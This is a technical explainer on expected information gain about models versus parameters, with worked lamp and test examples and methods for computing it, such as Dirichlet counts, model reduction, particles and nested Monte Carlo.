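# Choosing actions by expected information gain about models and about parameters

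## What are models, parameters and expected information gain?

Expected information gain is a score for a possible action, based on how much its result should, on average, reduce uncertainty about a chosen unknown. A company planning a drug trial can use it to pick doses, and a robot can use it to decide where to point a camera. Two fields use the score heavily. In Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s, the action is an experiment. In active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience, the action can be anything an agent does, including an eye movement, and the agent weighs expected information against the outcomes it prefers.

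Which action has the highest expected information gain depends on what the agent is trying to learn. It may want to learn which model is right, that is, how its surroundings are structured. Or it may take that structure as given and want to learn only the model's parameters, which are the numbers in it. Active inference already had one score for information about parameters and another for information about the current state of the surroundings. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for information about the model.

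### A lamp and a switch

Suppose someone moves into a house with a switch in the hall and a lamp in the next room. The lamp often lights when the switch is up, but it sometimes lights when the switch is down too. The connection may be loose, or the lamp may be on a separate circuit that the switch doesn't control. Under the "wired" model, the lamp lights with one probability when the switch is up and a different one when the switch is down. Under the "unwired" model, it lights with some fixed probability, whatever the position of the switch.

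A model, or structure, is a hypothesis about which things depend on which, and in what form, with the numbers left unspecified. Those numbers are the parameters, and the unwired model has one while the wired model has two. A lamp that responds to its switch 95 times in 100 and a lamp that responds 60 times in 100 fall under the same model with different parameters. Whether a lamp behind a closed door is lit is a hidden state, meaning an unobserved fact that can change from one moment to the next while the parameters stay fixed. The two models form the candidate set, the list of structures that the newcomer considers possible.

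The line between model and parameter is partly a matter of convention. A wired model whose two probabilities are equal behaves exactly like the unwired one, so the unwired model is also the wired model with its parameters restricted. Friston and colleagues use this to write their rival models as different starting beliefs about the parameters of one fuller model. The distinction still matters in practice, because an observation can help a lot with one of the questions "does the switch do anything?" and "how often does it fail?" and hardly at all with the other.

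### Prior, posterior and evidence

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities. Its beliefs before an observation are the prior and its beliefs afterwards are the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For parameters θ inside a model m, with data y:

p(θ | y, m) = p(y | θ, m) × p(θ | m) / p(y | m)

The denominator, p(y | m), is the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over the parameter values the prior allows. Statisticians call it the model evidence or the marginal likelihood (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*). Within a single model it only makes the posterior add up to one, but it matters when comparing models because a model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its evidence.

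Suppose the newcomer tries the lamp's switch eight times, four up and four down, and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally credible for each probability. Under the unwired model, all nine possible totals of lit trials (0 to 8) are equally likely. Under the wired model, there are five possible counts of lit trials for "up" and five for "down", which makes 25 equally likely pairs.

Suppose the lamp lights on all four "up" trials and on none of the "down" trials. Under the wired model, this record has a probability of 1/25. Under the unwired model, the probability that the lamp lights four times in total is 1/9, split equally among 70 possible orderings, so this record has a probability of 1/630. The evidence favours "wired" by about 25 to 1.

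Suppose instead that the lamp lights on three of the four "up" trials and on all four "down" trials. With its best parameter values, the wired model fits this record about twice as well as the unwired model does with its own best value. Yet the wired model's evidence is lower, 1/100 against 1/72. If the two models were equally probable at the start, the unwired model now has a probability of 58%. This happens because each model's probabilities for all possible records must sum to one, and the wired model assigns much of that total to records in which the switch makes a large difference, unlike this one. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian methods for adaptive models*, describes this as a quantitative form of Occam's razor, in which over-complex models come out less probable even though their flexibility lets them fit the data better. Nobody has to add a penalty for complexity by hand, but the size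 of the penalty depends on the prior, so a newcomer with firmer opinions about how switches behave would have got different figures.

### Entropy and divergence

Scoring an action by what it teaches requires a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is Shannon's entropy, from his 1948 theory of communication:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum is over all possible values of x. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. If their probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits, and if one of them is certain, the entropy is 0.

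The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of beliefs about the same thing:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. With the posterior as p and the prior as q, it measures how far an observation moved the agent's beliefs. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so moving from 50–50 to 90–10 gives 0.531 bits, while moving from 90–10 back to 50–50 gives 0.737 bits.

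The divergence also shows the Occam effect. The logarithm of the evidence equals accuracy minus complexity, where accuracy is the log-probability of the data averaged over the posterior and complexity is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Active inference uses the same two terms. Friston and colleagues define variational free energy, which their agents minimise during learning, as complexity minus accuracy. In the second lamp record, the wired model's accuracy is 0.05 nats higher than the other model's, but its complexity is 0.38 nats higher. Its log evidence is therefore 0.33 nats lower, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of 100 to 72.

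### Expected information gain in two forms

Before acting, an agent does not know which result it will get, so it has to average over the possible results, weighting each by how probable it currently thinks that result is. Let a be the action, y its result and θ now whatever the agent wants to learn about. The expected information gain is

EIG(a) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, a)]

which is the present uncertainty about θ minus the uncertainty that the agent expects to have left. The second form has the same value:

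EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, a)]

Here the first term is the uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain because of noise even if the agent knew θ. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (van Sloun, 2024) uses this second form for an ultrasound scanner that chooses its own measurements.

The two forms agree because Bayes' rule can be rearranged as p(θ | y, a) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, a) / p(y | a). Taking logarithms and averaging over θ and y jointly turns the left side into the first form and the right side into the second. This quantity is also the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, and information theorists call it the mutual information between θ and y.

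In the first form, the present uncertainty is the same for every action, so ranking actions by expected gain is the same as ranking them by how little uncertainty they are expected to leave. The second form shows why a result can be unpredictable without being informative. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, but all of it is noise, so the toss provides no information about the lamp.

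θ can be almost anything. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that it could be the location of a function's maximum, or a prediction that someone will need later, instead of a parameter. It can also be the identity of the right model. For a parameter on a continuous scale, the entropy depends on the units, so a delay has a different entropy in seconds than in minutes, but the expected information gain is the same in both.

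### A test that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the newcomer borrows a circuit tester that reports "wired" or "unwired" and is right 90% of the time, whichever is true. The two models start with a probability of 50% each.

In the first form, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Whichever report it gets, it will be 90% sure of one model, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

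The second form gives the same answer. The two reports are equally likely beforehand, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. An agent that knew the truth would still be unsure whether the tester would err, and that uncertainty is 0.469 bits. Subtracting it from 1 bit leaves 0.531 bits. A perfect tester would provide the full 1 bit, so an error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information.

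Suppose the first report is "wired" and the agent considers using the tester again, with independent errors. The agent expects a second "wired" with a probability of 82%, so its uncertainty about the result is 0.680 bits. Subtracting the noise, which is still 0.469 bits, gives an expected gain of 0.211 bits. This is lower than for the first use because the agent has less left to learn from the tester, which is as accurate as before.

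If the second report contradicts the first, the agent returns to 50–50 and has a full bit of uncertainty, more than it had before the second test. A single result can therefore leave an agent less certain, but expected information gain, which averages over the possible results, is never negative. The divergence counts the same return to 50–50 as a shift of 0.737 bits because beliefs moved a long way. The two measures can have opposite signs for a single result, and they agree only when averaged over both possible reports, where each gives 0.211 bits.

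### Choosing, observing, updating, choosing again

An agent that uses the score repeatedly computes the expected gain of each available action under its current beliefs, takes the action with the highest, observes the result, updates by Bayes' rule, and starts again with the posterior as its new prior. Rainforth and colleagues call this the traditional form of adaptive design and judge it usually more effective than fixing all the experiments in advance, because each choice can use the earlier results. In the newcomer's case, if another measurement, on a separate question, always had an expected gain of 0.3 bits, the agent should use the tester first and then switch to that measurement.

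The information gains from successive actions add up to the total gain as long as the agent updates its beliefs about everything in its model, including quantities it isn't interested in for their own sake. For example, two uses of the tester gain 0.531 and then 0.211 bits, for a total of 0.742 bits. An agent that skips part of the update loses information it could have used in later choices.

In van Sloun's scanner, the action is a pulse of sound into the body, the observation is the echo, and the update is a revised belief about the anatomy. The anatomy is a hidden state, and the scanner chooses pulses only to learn about it. Many agents also have other goals, which complicates their choice of action.

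The score depends on current beliefs, so the agent has to recompute it on every pass. Friston and colleagues conclude that no agent can learn a fixed rule that maps observations to the most informative action, because the right action changes as the agent learns. A rule that took the whole history as its input would avoid this problem, and Huan and colleagues survey methods that train policies of roughly that kind. Those methods also look several experiments ahead. The plain loop picks the action with the best immediate gain, so it can miss an action that is uninformative itself but sets up an informative one.

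### Lindley and MacKay

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced expected information gain in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He applied Shannon's entropy, which Shannon had devised for messages, to beliefs about a parameter before and after an experiment. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. It therefore differed from measures of an experiment's worth to someone who must then act. Lindley later joined the two approaches in his 1972 review of Bayesian statistics, which, as Loredo recounts in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, treated information as one possible utility among others.

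Expected information gain requires a prior, which not everyone accepted. Finch (1964), in *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I*, tried to build a theory of experimental information that assigned no probabilities to hypotheses. The more lasting obstacle was that the averages in both forms are hard to compute outside simple cases. Huan and colleagues describe such criteria as largely intractable half a century ago. Faster computers and better algorithms have since changed that, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes Lindley's objective as widely adopted.

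David MacKay brought the idea to machine learning, where the experiment is the choice of the next training example. His paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) notes that a learner can do better by selecting its data than by taking whatever arrives. It derives three criteria for selecting data, depending on whether the aim is to learn about a model's parameters, its predictions in some region of interest, or which of two models is right. All three assume that the correct hypothesis is among those under consideration, which MacKay thought might prove their main weakness.

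## How does the total gain divide between models and parameters?

The total gain is the expected information gain about the model and its parameters together. It equals the expected gain about which model is right plus the expected gain about the parameters within each model, averaged over the models and weighted by their probabilities. These two terms correspond to two of MacKay's aims, finding the right model and learning a model's parameters. The equality is the chain rule for mutual information, and it holds for every action and every set of beliefs.

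### Deriving the chain rule

The derivation applies the second form of expected information gain to the model and parameters together, to the model alone, and to the parameters once the model is known. Let m be the model, θ its parameters and y the result of action a. Then:

Total gain = H[p(y | a)] − average over m and θ of H[p(y | θ, m, a)]

Gain over models = H[p(y | a)] − average over m of H[p(y | m, a)]

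Gain over parameters = average over m of H[p(y | m, a)] − average over m and θ of H[p(y | θ, m, a)]

The term H[p(y | m, a)] is the uncertainty about the result for an agent that knows the model but not its parameters. It has a minus sign in the gain over models and a plus sign in the gain over parameters, so it cancels when the two are added to give the total gain. Kleinegesse and Gutmann (2021), in *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds*, treat each of the three gains as a score for a different experimental aim.

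*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule in a system that searches for scientific laws. A language model proposes equations, and a numerical program fits them and picks the next experiment. One example is a drug that slows an enzyme, either by competing with the enzyme's substrate (the molecule it acts on) or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Both accounts may fit the early measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when the substrate is abundant, so a measurement under that condition has a high gain over models. A measurement without the drug does little to distinguish the two accounts, but it can narrow down the maximum reaction rate, which is a parameter in both.

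The agent computes p(y | m, a) by averaging model m's predictions over the parameter values it still considers possible. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, point out that knowing the right model is therefore not enough to know how likely each result is. They add that a model's average predictions change as the agent learns about the parameters.

The gain over parameters weights each model's contribution by the probability the agent currently gives that model. If the agent gives a model a 1% chance, a test that would reveal a full bit about that model's parameter adds only 0.01 bits to the score. Evidence for a model therefore gives more weight to questions about its parameters. The weights also depend on which models are candidates. In Yuh and colleagues' system, the probabilities cover only the equations in the current pool, so a newly proposed equation can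 change the score of every experiment.

### Borth's total entropy criterion

David Borth proposed the total gain as a way to choose experiments in 1975, in a paper on the "dual problem" of telling models apart and estimating their parameters. His criterion concerns the entropy of the agent's beliefs about both, which divides in the same way as the gain:

Total entropy = H[p(m)] + average over m of H[p(θ | m)]

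The best experiment is the one expected to most reduce the joint entropy of the model and its parameters. *A synthetic likelihood-based Laplace approximation for efficient design of biological processes* (2019) notes that this is equivalent to maximizing the information gain on their joint distribution. In *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019) build the criterion by adding a score for estimating parameters to a score for discriminating between models.

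The entropy of a continuous parameter depends on its units, so a single result can seem to raise or lower the total entropy just by moving probability between models whose parameters are in different units. These changes in entropy cancel in the average over results, because a model's expected probability after a test equals its probability before it.

Moffat and colleagues simplify the total gain to the entropy of the predicted result minus the entropy due to noise. An experiment therefore scores highly when the agent cannot predict the result but each model, with its parameters fixed, would give a precise prediction. If every experiment has the same amount of noise, as with an instrument whose errors always have the same spread, the agent can simply choose the experiment with the least predictable result. This rule fails when the noise varies, because it would make the agent choose the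 noisiest instrument.

Trials of the criterion have had mixed results. McGree (2017), in *Developments of the total entropy utility function*, recommends it for general use when the model is uncertain, but Sloman and colleagues found that it had no consistent advantage in identifying the right model when the priors were wrong.

### Four tests

Suppose that two models are equally likely and that each has one parameter, which is high or low at even odds. That makes four equally likely possibilities and 2 bits of uncertainty, one about the model and one about the parameter. The agent can run one of four tests:

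- Test A reports which model is right, and is correct 90% of the time.
- Test B reports whether the parameter is high or low, and is correct 95% of the time.
- Test C gives a yes or a no. Under model 1 it always gives a yes. Under model 2 it gives a yes if the parameter is high and a no if it is low.
- Test D is the toss of a fair coin.

All figures in the table are in bits.

| Test | Uncertainty about the result | Noise | Gain over models | Gain over parameters | Total gain |
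|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| B | 1 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| C | 0.811 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test A works like the circuit tester for the lamp, and its result does not depend on the parameter. Test B is a similar but more accurate test of the parameter. It has no gain over models because "high" and "low" are equally likely under both models.

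For test C, the agent expects a yes with 75% probability, so its uncertainty about the result is 0.811 bits. If it knew the model, it would have no uncertainty under model 1 and 1 bit under model 2, an average of 0.5 bits. The gain over models is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. If it also knew the parameter, it could predict the result with certainty, so the remaining 0.5 bits are all gain over parameters.

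The first form of expected information gain gives the same figures. A no, which has a probability of 25%, identifies both the model and the parameter, because only model 2 with a low parameter produces it. After a yes, the agent gives model 1 a probability of two thirds, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the model. The expected uncertainty about the model therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits. A yes gives no information about the parameter under model 1 but identifies it under model 2, so the expected uncertainty about the parameter falls from 1 bit to 0.5.

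An agent that considers only the gain about models picks test A, one that considers only the gain about parameters picks B, and one that uses the total gain picks C. Test C ranks second on each of the two separate gains, and its result is the most predictable of the four. It still has the largest total gain because none of the uncertainty in its result comes from noise.

*Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) suggests dividing the gain over models by the models' prior entropy, which is the most that any experiment could be expected to reveal about them. By this measure, test A should provide 53% of the available information about the models and test C 31%. The same limit applies to a whole series of experiments, so with two equally likely models the agent can expect to gain at most 1 bit about them, however many tests it runs. A continuous parameter has no such limit, because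 there is always another decimal place to learn. In a long series, most of the total gain can therefore come from parameters.

The division between the two gains can change from one test to the next. Suppose the agent runs test C and gets a yes. Running it again would be pointless, because all three remaining possibilities produce a yes. Test B now has the highest total gain, at 0.648 bits, and 0.172 of those bits are about the model, up from zero. Test B now provides information about the model because the yes means that the parameter must be high if model 2 is right, so a report of "low" counts against model 2.

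### When the gain over parameters already includes the models

So far, "gain over parameters" has meant the gain within each model, averaged over the models. It can also mean the gain under a mixture. In that case, the agent combines its models' beliefs about the parameters into one belief, weighting each model by its probability, and calculates how much it expects a result to reduce the uncertainty in that combined belief. If the model affects results only through its parameters, the mixture version already includes the gain over models.

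The lamp meets this condition, because the unwired model is the wired model with its two probabilities set equal. If an agent knew both probabilities, learning whether there is a wire would not improve its predictions about the lamp.

The proof applies the chain rule in both orders. With the model first, the total gain is the gain over models plus the gain over parameters within models. With the parameters first, it is the gain over parameters under the mixture plus whatever a result would teach about the model to an agent that already knew the parameters. Under the condition, that last term is zero. Therefore:

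Gain over parameters under the mixture = gain over models + gain over parameters within models

An agent that scores its actions by the mixture version already uses the total gain. If it adds a separate term for models, it counts the information about models twice.

We can show the effect with the four tests by numbering the four possibilities from 1 to 4 and treating that number as the parameter. The number determines the model, so the condition holds, and the gain over the number is the total gain. Adding the gain over models again raises test C's score to 1.122 bits, although a yes-or-no answer can give at most 1 bit. Test A rises to 1.062 bits and test B stays at 0.714. Test C still ranks first, but if it were unavailable, the double-counting agent would pick A, while an agent using the total gain would pick B. Someone might have good reason to value a bit about the model more than a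 bit about the parameter and could weight the two accordingly, but the score would then reflect that preference as well as the amount of information.

When the condition fails, the opposite error can occur, and the sum is less than the true total. This happens if the parameter is again just "high" or "low", whichever model is right, but the results of tests A and C now depend directly on the model. If the agent ignores the models when it scores the parameter, test C's gain about the parameter is only 0.311 bits. Adding its gain about models, also 0.311 bits, gives 0.622, which is less than its true total of 0.811, and the agent would wrongly pick B. The sum is too low because test C's result reveals more about the model and parameter together than the sum of what it reveals about each separately. The within-model version avoids both errors because adding it to the gain about models always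 gives the total.

Friston and colleagues use a score with separate terms for models and parameters. Their rival models are different starting beliefs about the same table of result probabilities, A, so the condition holds. If the agent computed the gain over A under the exact mixture, a separate model term would add nothing. Their formula writes the model term as if the agent already knew A, and taken literally, such a term is always zero. They instead compute the change in the models' probabilities that follows from a change in the agent's beliefs about A, and this can be positive.

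Friston and colleagues do not use the exact mixture, however. Their agent stores its beliefs about a set of probabilities as Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of outcomes. It starts from a single set of counts, the average of the different models' counts. This averaging loses information about how the probabilities are related to one another.

For example, suppose a game has two buttons and two equally likely rules: either both buttons always win or both always lose. One press reveals the rule, so under the exact mixture the first press has an expected gain of 1 bit and the other button then has none. Averaging the counts gives each button half a win and half a loss, with no connection between the buttons. Under these counts, the first press has an expected gain of 0.443 bits over parameters. After a win, these counts still give the other button an expected gain of 0.443 bits, although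 it is now certain to win.

Adding the exact gain over models to these figures gives 1.443 bits for the first press and 0.443 for pressing the other button afterwards. A result that can only be a win or a loss carries at most 1 bit, so the sum still counts some information twice. But it correctly gives the first press a much higher score than the second, which the averaged counts did not. The model term in such a scheme partly repeats the parameter term and partly restores what the averaging lost. Friston and colleagues distinguish learning under an average of models from inferring which model is right. Their approximation lets the agent act and learn without maintaining several models at once. Measuring how much the extra term improves the agent's choices requires simulations such as their three-ball task.

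### Models that no test can separate

A result can change the relative probabilities of two models only if the models assign it different probabilities. If they assign the same probabilities to the results of an action, as both models do for test B, that action has no gain over models. If they assign the same probability to every possible series of results from every available action, no amount of data will change their relative probabilities.

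Models that agree about the next result may still disagree about later ones. Before the newcomer has tried the switch, both lamp models give the lamp a 50% chance of lighting, whatever the switch position. The first trial therefore has no gain over models, and its gain over parameters is 0.279 bits. An agent that looked only one step ahead and cared only about models would have no reason to try the switch.

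Suppose the newcomer tries the switch in the "up" position and the lamp lights. Under both models, the probability that it will light again with the switch up is now two thirds, so another "up" trial still has no gain over models. With the switch down, the probability is also two thirds under the unwired model, but it stays at one half under the wired model, where an "up" trial provides no evidence about "down". A "down" trial would now gain 0.021 bits over models and 0.238 bits over parameters. If the newcomer never moves the switch from "up", the two models will keep making the same predictions and their probabilities will stay at 50–50.

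### Moving the line between model and parameter

Changing the units of a parameter or swapping the names of two models has no effect on any of the gains. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) notes that the same is true of any other invertible transformation of the parameters, such as replacing a rate with its logarithm. However, reclassifying a parameter as part of the model can change how the total gain divides between models and parameters.

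Suppose the agent facing the four tests treats "model 2 with a high parameter" and "model 2 with a low parameter" as two separate models, each with a probability of one quarter, and leaves model 1 unchanged. Test C's gain over models rises from 0.311 to 0.811 bits, and its gain over parameters falls from 0.5 to 0. Test A's gain over models is still 0.531 bits. An agent that cares only about models therefore switches from A to C, although its beliefs about the world and the tests have not changed. The total gain of each test also stays the same. If the agent instead put all four possibilities into one model with a four-valued parameter, every test's gain over models would be zero.

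The gain over models thus has a definite value only after someone decides which differences count as differences between models. Often there is a natural choice. For instance, the newcomer has practical reasons to care whether a wire exists. Where the division is arbitrary, the total gain is the safer score because it doesn't depend on how the differences are divided.

If the list includes the same model twice and the two copies share the original's probability, each test's expected gain over models stays the same in bits, because the copies make the same predictions. But the duplicate adds uncertainty that no test can remove. With two copies of model 1 at one quarter each, the prior entropy of the list rises from 1 to 1.5 bits, and the share of that entropy that test A is expected to remove falls from 53% to 35%.

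If the agent instead gives every entry on the list the same probability, the duplicate changes its beliefs about the world. With two copies of model 1 and one of model 2, model 1 starts out twice as probable as model 2. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) discusses this problem for models that differ in which variables they use to make a prediction. George first noted the problem in 1999 under the name "dilution". The paper's remedy is to group closely correlated variables and give each group the same total prior probability, so that near-copies share their group's probability.

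The list of rules in the three-ball task has duplicates of this kind. The agent has to work out which ball's colour is the correct answer, and each rule uses the colour of one ball to pick out the ball with the answer. A fixed rule such as "always the left ball" appears three times, once for each ball that could nominally decide. There are three fixed rules, so six of the 81 entries are redundant, although Friston and colleagues count 79 distinct rules. Their agent commits to a rule only when one entry is far more probable than all the others combined. If a fixed rule were true, its three entries would stay equally probable, at no more than a third each, and the agent could never commit to it on the evidence.

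## How does an agent compute the two gains?

The four tests involved only four possibilities, so their gains took a few lines of arithmetic. Most agents face many possible results and unknown probabilities that can take any value between 0 and 1. The averaged predictions, p(y | m, a) for each model and p(y | a) for all models together, are usually the hardest part to compute. For simple tables of probabilities, formulas give both exactly. In other cases the agent has to estimate them, and the methods differ in how much computation they need and what kind of error they tend to make.

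### Counting outcomes

For one position of the lamp's switch, an agent needs only two Dirichlet counts, one for "lit" and one for "unlit". Counts of (1,1) mean the agent considers every probability of "lit" from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Each trial adds one to the matching count, and a count divided by the total gives the predicted probability of that outcome. The same rules hold for three or more outcomes.

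Let a_i be the count for outcome i and a_0 the total. If outcome i occurs, the agent's beliefs about the probabilities move by

W_i = 1/a_i − 1/a_0 + ln(a_0/a_i) + ψ(a_i) − ψ(a_0)

where ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. W_i is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, in nats. The gain over parameters is the average of W_i over the outcomes, weighted by their predicted probabilities a_i/a_0. Friston and colleagues use this formula and also give an approximation:

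W_i ≈ 1/(2a_i) − 1/(2a_0)

With counts of (1,1), ψ(1) − ψ(2) is −1, so both outcomes give 1 − 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193 nats. This equals the 0.279 bits that the newcomer could expect to gain from the first trial of the switch. With counts of (10,10), the gain is only 0.024 nats. The agent predicts 50–50 in both cases, but after eighteen more trials it attributes nearly all of its uncertainty about the result to noise.

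The approximation gives 0.25 and 0.025 nats for these two cases. Its average over the outcomes simplifies to the number of outcomes minus one, divided by twice the total count. The expected gain from visiting a state therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past visits, regardless of what the agent observed there.

The approximation fails when counts are far below one. Friston and colleagues mention 1/32 as a count small enough to switch a parameter off. If both outcomes had that count, the approximation would give 8 nats for a single yes-or-no result, which can provide at most 0.693 nats. The exact formula gives 0.645 nats.

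Uncertainty about hidden states causes a different error. For each action, Friston and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities of the outcomes by those of the states, and weight W by the products. This is exact if the agent knows which state it will be in. Otherwise, it can pair an outcome with a state that rarely produces it. For two equally likely states with counts of (9,1) and (1,9), this method gives a gain of 0.189 nats, but the true gain is at most 0.042 nats, even if the agent later finds out which state it was in.

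The formula otherwise needs only a few operations for each entry in the table. But it treats each state's probabilities as unrelated to the others', so it leaves out connections like the one between the two game buttons.

### Bayesian model reduction

An agent can use the same counts to score whole models. Bayesian model reduction computes the evidence for a simpler model from the fitted beliefs of a fuller one, without fitting the simpler model to the data. It requires the two models to differ only in their priors. *Bayesian model reduction* (2018), by Friston, Parr and Zeidman, gives versions for Gaussian, Dirichlet and several other families of distributions.

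Let a be the full model's prior counts, r the reduced model's prior counts and n the tally of outcomes observed so far. Then

evidence for reduced / evidence for full = [B(r + n) / B(r)] ÷ [B(a + n) / B(a)]

Here B is the beta function. For two counts, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), where Γ is the gamma function, so B(x, 1) = 1/x.

For example, the full model might have a Beta(1,1) prior and the reduced model a Beta(3,1) prior, which has a mean success probability of 3/4. After three successes and no failures, the counts become (4,1) under the full model and (6,1) under the reduced one. The full model's evidence is B(4,1)/B(1,1) = 1/4 and the reduced model's is B(6,1)/B(3,1) = (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2, so the data are twice as probable under the reduced model.

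No refitting is necessary, because the agent can also compute the same ratio from the two priors and the full model's posterior. It divides the reduced prior by the full prior at each value θ of the success probability, then averages the result over the full model's posterior. In this example, the ratio of the priors is 3θ² and the posterior average of θ² is 2/3, which gives 2 again. The reduced model does well because its prior was already concentrated on the values of θ that are most probable under the full model's posterior.

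When this average has no formula, the agent can estimate it from samples. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) advises starting from the broadest available prior. If the full model's prior is narrow, its posterior is narrow too, and the samples may miss the region where a reduced model places high probability. This makes the estimate erratic.

According to Friston and colleagues, the method is exact when the full model's posterior is exact and the priors of both models are conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that updating them gives a distribution of the same family. Dirichlet counts meet the second condition. They also make the choice of full model matter less, because the full model's prior appears only in the formula's second ratio, which is the same for every reduced model and cancels when the agent compares them. The averaged starting counts that Friston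 and colleagues use therefore don't distort the comparison as long as the agent can see every state. If some states are hidden, the agent has to use its averaged beliefs to divide each observation among the states it might have been in, so the tallies become approximate.

To get the gain over models, the agent applies the formula to the tallies that each possible result would produce. It adds one to the matching count, recomputes every model's evidence and works out the models' new probabilities. It then averages the remaining uncertainty over the results. If (1,1) and (3,1) are two equally probable models, the first trial has an expected gain over models of 0.049 bits. After three successes, the expected gain from a fourth trial is only 0.004 bits, because the probability of another success is 80% under the first model and 86% under the second, so the result would do little to distinguish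 them.

Friston and colleagues' equations use a shortcut: they add all the predicted outcomes to the tallies at once, as fractions of a count, and measure how far the models' probabilities move. This can miss information completely. For example, a button might nearly always win under one rule, with counts of (1, 1/32), and nearly always lose under another, with counts of (1/32, 1). If the rules are equally probable, one press has an exact gain over models of 0.804 bits. The shortcut adds half a win and half a loss, which favours neither rule, so the computed gain is zero. Treating the outcomes separately would avoid this but require one evaluation per outcome.

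Friston and colleagues also compute the gain over models only for the next action. The gain from a later action depends on how earlier results would have changed the counts, so to score a sequence of actions, the agent must update its beliefs along every imagined future.

### Weighted particles

Many models have parameters that no set of counts can summarise, such as the rates in a differential equation. An agent can then represent its beliefs about each model's parameters by a set of particles, which are specific parameter values with weights that add up to one. Sequential Monte Carlo is a method for keeping such a set up to date. Moffat and colleagues use it as follows, with a separate set for each model:

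1. Draw particles from the model's prior and give them equal weights.
2. After each result, multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to that result.
3. Add up the new weights. The sum estimates the probability that the model gave to the result, and the product of these sums over all the results so far estimates the model's evidence.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one again.
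5. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a fresh set in proportion to the weights, then move each particle by small random steps that leave the posterior unchanged.

For example, a model of the lamp might have three particles, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a weight of 1/3. If the lamp lights, the agent multiplies each weight by its particle's value, which gives 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267. These add up to 0.5, the probability the model gave to "lit", and dividing by that sum rescales them to 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squares of the rescaled weights. Here it is 2.4, so the weighted set is worth about 2.4 equally weighted particles. Agents commonly redraw the set when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

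The agent computes both gains from the same particles. For each action and each possible result, it averages the particles' predictions within a model to get p(y | m, a), then averages over the models to get p(y | a). Before the first trial, the three particles give a gain over parameters of 0.185 bits. The exact gain for a uniform prior is 0.279 bits, so three particles are far too few.

The amount of computation grows with the product of the numbers of actions, results, models and particles. Moffat and colleagues' study of predators has 300 actions and over 45,000 combinations of action and result, and each combination needs a calculation for every particle in four models. McGree likewise used particles to estimate the total gain for discrete results. An agent can't sum over every possible result when the results are continuous.

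Particles are least reliable for wrong models. Moffat and colleagues found that a new observation could shift a wrong model's posterior so far that the effective sample size fell to about 1. Redrawing then copies the few particles that still have substantial weight, and the random steps may not spread the copies out enough. This makes the estimates of the gains less accurate, including the gain over models, which depends on the wrong model's predictions as much as the right one's. Moffat and colleagues suggest introducing these observations gradually, through a series of intermediate distributions.

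### Nested Monte Carlo

For continuous results, the standard method is to simulate. The agent draws a parameter value from its beliefs, simulates a result y of the action, and calculates how much more probable that value makes y than the agent's beliefs as a whole do. The average of the logarithm of this ratio is the expected information gain. The denominator, p(y | a), is itself an average that the agent must estimate from a second batch of draws, so one simulation sits inside another. With N simulated results and M inner draws for each, the estimate is

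(1/N) Σ { ln p(y_i | θ_i, a) − ln [(1/M) Σ p(y_i | θ_ij, a)] }

*Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) explains that N controls the variance and M controls the bias. The bias comes from taking the logarithm of the inner average. An average that is too low reduces the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it, so on average the estimated log-probability is too low and the estimated gain is too high.

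The first trial of the lamp has a true gain of 0.193 nats. With one inner draw per result, nested Monte Carlo gives 0.5 nats on average, however many results the agent simulates. With 10 inner draws it gives 0.211, and with 100 it gives 0.195. The size of the bias also depends on the action, so too few inner draws can change which action looks best.

*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) shows that halving the typical error takes four times as many simulated results and twice as many inner draws for each, so eight times the computation. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives the same rate for smooth functions and confirms that some bias can remain for any finite M. The problem is worst for precise measurements, because if only a narrow range of parameter values could have produced a result, almost all the inner draws miss that range and contribute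 nearly nothing. Drawing them from an approximation to the posterior instead, and correcting the weights, helps.

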